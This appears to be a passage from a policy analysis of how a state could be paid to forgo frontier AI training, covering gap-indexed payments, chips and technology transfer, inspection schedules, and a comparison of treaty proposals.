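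The payer would prefer to measure the gap with public benchmarks, which probably understate it, while the state would prefer hard private tests. A payer that hosts frontier developers may also be able to reduce the measured gap by influencing when they release their models. If they held new models back for two months, the gap could fall from 4 months to 2, reducing the payment to the state by 1.7 units. No company would delay a product to save its government so little, but a delay for safety reasons would have the same effect on the payment.

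A neutral testing body could reduce these problems by using private tests and averaging the results over a quarter, since the gap jumps with every major release. The contract would also need rules for ties and for whether unreleased models count. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, proposes that the United States and China exchange updates on their developers' internal capabilities. If both countries also gave these updates to the testing body in confidence, it could count unreleased models when measuring the gap.

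A published figure may also affect whether states race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models rivals that choose between safety and speed with different amounts of information about each other. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. An official report that the gap had narrowed could therefore encourage a state to try to catch up just as its payment fell.

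The index must also stop counting calendar months if the leaders pause. Otherwise, after a year, it would put the state's loss at 11.0 units when the actual loss was still 3.6. Measuring capability and converting it to months at the rate of progress before the pause would avoid this.

Insurance is less sensitive to measurement error. Current estimates of the gap in general capability run from three to six months, so none would trigger insurance that pays only above six months. Once the gap passed the trigger, a one-month error would change the payment by about 0.7 units at first and slightly less as the gap grew. A fixed sum due in full at six months would give both sides much more reason to dispute a difference of a few days in the measured gap.

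### Chips and technology as payment

The state needs chips to run any large model, open or closed. In the illustration, the open model is worth 16.4 units a year to the state at a gap of 4 months, 12.8 at 9 months and 11.0 at 12 months. Without chips, the state would lose all of this value, whereas lacking the frontier model loses it only 3.6 units at a gap of 4 months. So when the gap is small, chips give the payer far more leverage than access to models does. The hypothetical state already has 2,000 chips, which limits this leverage, but it will need replacements.

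The same chips can also train models, so a generous payment in chips could give the state what it lacks for a breakout. The payer could instead offer computing time in a foreign data centre, but could revoke that as easily as access to a model. Chips that permit only approved uses would be better. Scher and colleagues want states to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for this, but expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

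The payer could also share technical knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leading state that does this to keep a laggard out of a race. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research. Each discovery brings a continuing benefit, which they split if both have it. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI, which greatly benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. The July 2022 version of the paper is a preliminary draft, and it doesn't appear to have been published in a journal since.

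Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

In one numerical example, the deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. Keeping one discovery to itself is worth roughly 8.6 to the leader over time, while accidents in the renewed race would reduce its payoff by about 2.7, so the leader shares only if it has a real chance of losing. If losing were much less harmful to the leader, it wouldn't share at any distance, so higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach.

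Stafford and Trager also find cases in which sharing technology works but cash doesn't, and others in which only cash works. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind, so the leader has less and less reason to pay it. The laggard can see that the payments will stop, so it would resume research before they do. The leader expects this and would stop paying even earlier, so they never reach a deal. Cash fails in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

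Stafford and Trager don't consider open-weight models, which change this result. Open-weight models give the laggard part of the leader's technology for free, so the leader has less to offer. They also keep the laggard from falling as far behind under a cash deal, so its threat to resume training lasts longer.

Published weights don't reveal training methods, so the methods would be valuable to the state even if the gap were zero. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. When open-weight models are four months behind, a six-month-old model is worth nothing, but the unpublished methods behind it might save a national programme months of work.

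The main objection to sharing technology is that what makes it good compensation also brings the recipient closer to breakout. Even hosted access carries some of this risk, since a state can train a model on the frontier model's outputs. Scher recommends instead that developers protect their algorithms and data so that outsiders learn only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. He points to the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies nuclear weapon designs by default. Compensating states with recent training methods would undo much of that protection.

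The nuclear record is mixed on whether sharing civilian technology discourages weapons programmes. Non-nuclear states objected to the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted, and from 1967 the two countries revised it to promise the exchange of civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. But one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require commitments like the treaty's in return for help.

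Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, find a similar trade-off in an economic model where a leader and a laggard divide their resources between production and arms. A leader that fears future conflict may refuse to share a technology even when sharing would raise output. It may have less fear of conflict with a small state that has 2,000 chips than with a rival power. Stafford and Trager think some small-scale cheating could even help, because it makes laggards more willing to join without seriously threatening the leader.

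### Paying for inspection

The payer can also pay a state to accept inspectors without asking it to give up training. The state needs compensation only for Z, its yearly loss from being inspected, which doesn't depend on the gap. If Z is 0.7 and the payer offers 0.9, the state gains 0.2 whether open-weight models are 4 months behind or 12. If checking costs 1 unit, the payer spends 1.9 in total. This can't replace restraint for a payer that fears another frontier developer, because the state can still train frontier models under inspection.

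If a wider gap gave the state a reason to train, inspectors would probably see new chip orders before a frontier run began, and the payer could then offer to pay the state not to train. The contract could set that price in advance so that the state couldn't use its preparations to demand more.

The payer can also enforce this term more easily, because everyone can see when a state turns inspectors away, while secret training is hard to prove. If the payer pays after each completed visit, a state that refuses one loses the money immediately. A state could still hide an undeclared cluster, so inspectors would need some right to visit other sites.

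Inspection could also show which states have real programmes. In the earlier example, ten states applied, only four would otherwise have trained, and the payer lost 29 units by paying all of them. If inspectors could identify the four, the payer would spend about 17 units on promises worth 24. It would come out ahead if inspections cost less than about 0.7 units for each of the ten states, including compensation. Full inspections cost more than that, but a simple register of chips and large power contracts might not. Some states would still build partial programmes to qualify for the larger payment.

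### Inspection that tightens over time

Governments can agree when they sign a contract on how inspection will increase. For the general pause in Gan's model, deterring a breakout takes an average of one finding every 31 months at the start, every 22 months after a year and every 15 months after two years. In the main example, however, governments would stop being willing to pay for this schedule in month 18.9.

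A scheduled end to the pause can replace some inspections. If the leader restarts before the follower catches up, a breakout by the follower can't succeed, even if nobody notices it. In Gan's calibration, catching up takes 12 months at first, so an eleven-month pause would be safe from the follower without any inspections. After a year, catching up takes only 8.6 months, so the next pause would have to be shorter than that. A third, beginning around month 20, would have to last less than seven months. The parties would therefore have to meet more and more often, and a pause that they failed to renew would end.

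When a single state abstains while others keep training, the amount of inspection needed depends more on the state's number of chips than on the date. With 2,000 chips, the state would need about nineteen months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors would need to average only 0.015 findings a month for a 25% chance of catching it. With 32,000 chips, the run would take about five weeks, and inspectors would need to average 0.24 findings a month. Because each doubling of the state's computing power doubles the inspection needed, the contract could tie the number of visits to the size of the declared cluster and require a review before any large purchase of chips.

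These reviews would also be a good time to adjust the payment. Annual reviews may be too infrequent, because the gap can change by several months within a year. More frequent reviews keep the payment closer to the state's loss but give each side more chances to demand better terms. One compromise would be to update the payment every quarter using a formula that stays fixed for several years.

### Letting the state keep some research

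Some states mainly want skills, prestige or a model in their own language. At a gap of 4 months, the example state whose other benefits exceed its training costs by 4 units wants 7.6 units to forgo training, more than the payer with the constant gap can afford. If an exemption for national language models were worth 3 units to that state, the price would fall to 4.6 units and a deal would become possible.

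Such an exemption could use a test Scher proposes for restricting models capable of AI research. The test would limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A ministry could probably still get a good translation model within these limits. But inspectors would need to examine the training data, and a state could later train the model further on code.

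Joint safety research could also keep the state's researchers employed and give them some influence over how others build AI. The researchers would need access to advanced models, so the payer would have to limit what they learned about how to train such models. In this bargain, where the leaders keep training, the main benefit of joint research is probably that the state gives up less by forgoing training.

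In Gan's general pause, safety research has a more direct effect. If both countries do as much of it as the leader and can verify this, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by 32%. Applying the same cut to the risk that governments face when both comply lowers it from 10% to 6.8%. The value of cooperation then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the shortest response window at which both would still cooperate falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, so the agreement can last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The benefit disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

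Safety research may also make the threat to resume training more credible. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat is not an effective deterrent. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the leader to carry out its threat, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. The exact dates depend on invented inputs, but the result suggests that a country can fail to deter a race because it fears one too much.

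### What the main proposals ask, offer and check

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a coalition on safe AI, modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate AI at home and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, and shared benefits would help offset the burden. Under Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Neither proposal requires members to give up frontier training altogether.

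The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does require this, including from the United States and China. It would also require states to get approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, a threshold the hypothetical state's cluster would reach in about eighty minutes. Clare and colleagues offer options for sharing benefits but not a complete treaty.

| Proposal | What it asks | What it offers | How it checks |
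|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Domestic safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities | A share in AI's benefits | Mainly through members' own regulators |
| Belfield | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Advanced chips | A chip registry and random audits, later features on the chips themselves |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²², limits on research | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, intelligence and whistleblowers |
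| Clare and colleagues | Depends on the bargain, for example compliance with safety rules | Resources, access to models or financial proceeds | Depends on the bargain |

Belfield's offer holds its value best when the gap is small, because states need chips to run open-weight models. It is also easier to enforce than many nuclear controls. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Belfield's agreement would let a certified state train frontier models, so it would do more to reassure a payer that fears careless developers than one that wants fewer developers.

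The infrastructure that Scher and colleagues offer is similarly useful whatever the size of the gap. Their draft relies less on payment, because the United States and China could put great pressure on other states and impose sanctions where benefits weren't enough. If the leading states also complied, a state that gave up frontier training would need little compensation for the gap, though it might still want a lot for accepting research restrictions and inspections.

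O'Keefe's approach could include insurance or payment for inspection, since members would already have regulators and shared benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines redistribution, technology transfer and limits on dangerous capabilities. Its main aim is fair access for poorer countries, which a payer would need to keep separate from buying restraint.

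### Matching terms to conditions

A contract can combine several of these terms. A state might accept inspection now, receive insurance against the gap widening, and keep the right to train a national language model. The best combination depends on whether the state would otherwise train, what it values about training, and what the payer fears.

| Condition | Suitable terms | Main way they fail |
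|---|---|---|
| The gap is about 4 months and the state would otherwise train | A modest fixed payment, with a review if the gap changes | The gap widens by a month and the state loses by staying |
| The gap is small, may widen, and the state has no current reason to train | An unpaid promise with insurance above a trigger | The payer refuses to pay when the gap widens |
| The gap moves often and both sides trust a neutral testing body | Cash indexed to the gap, with a cap and a right to leave once the cap is reached | Withheld models or tuned benchmarks distort the measured gap |
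| The gap is 9 to 12 months and cash would cost too much | Access to current models, with a deposit against revocation | The state misuses the models or trains on their outputs |
| The state lacks chips to run open-weight models | Hosted computing time or monitored chips | The supplier cuts off the computing time, or the state uses the chips for a breakout |
| The state values skills or a national model more than frontier capability | An exemption for limited training, or joint safety research | The research brings the state closer to frontier training |
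| The payer can't tell whether the state would train | Payment for chip reports and inspections, with an option to buy restraint later | The state hides a cluster or builds a programme to qualify for more money |
| The state's computing power is growing | Inspections tied to the number of chips, with reviews before large purchases | The state's secrets make the extra inspections unacceptable |
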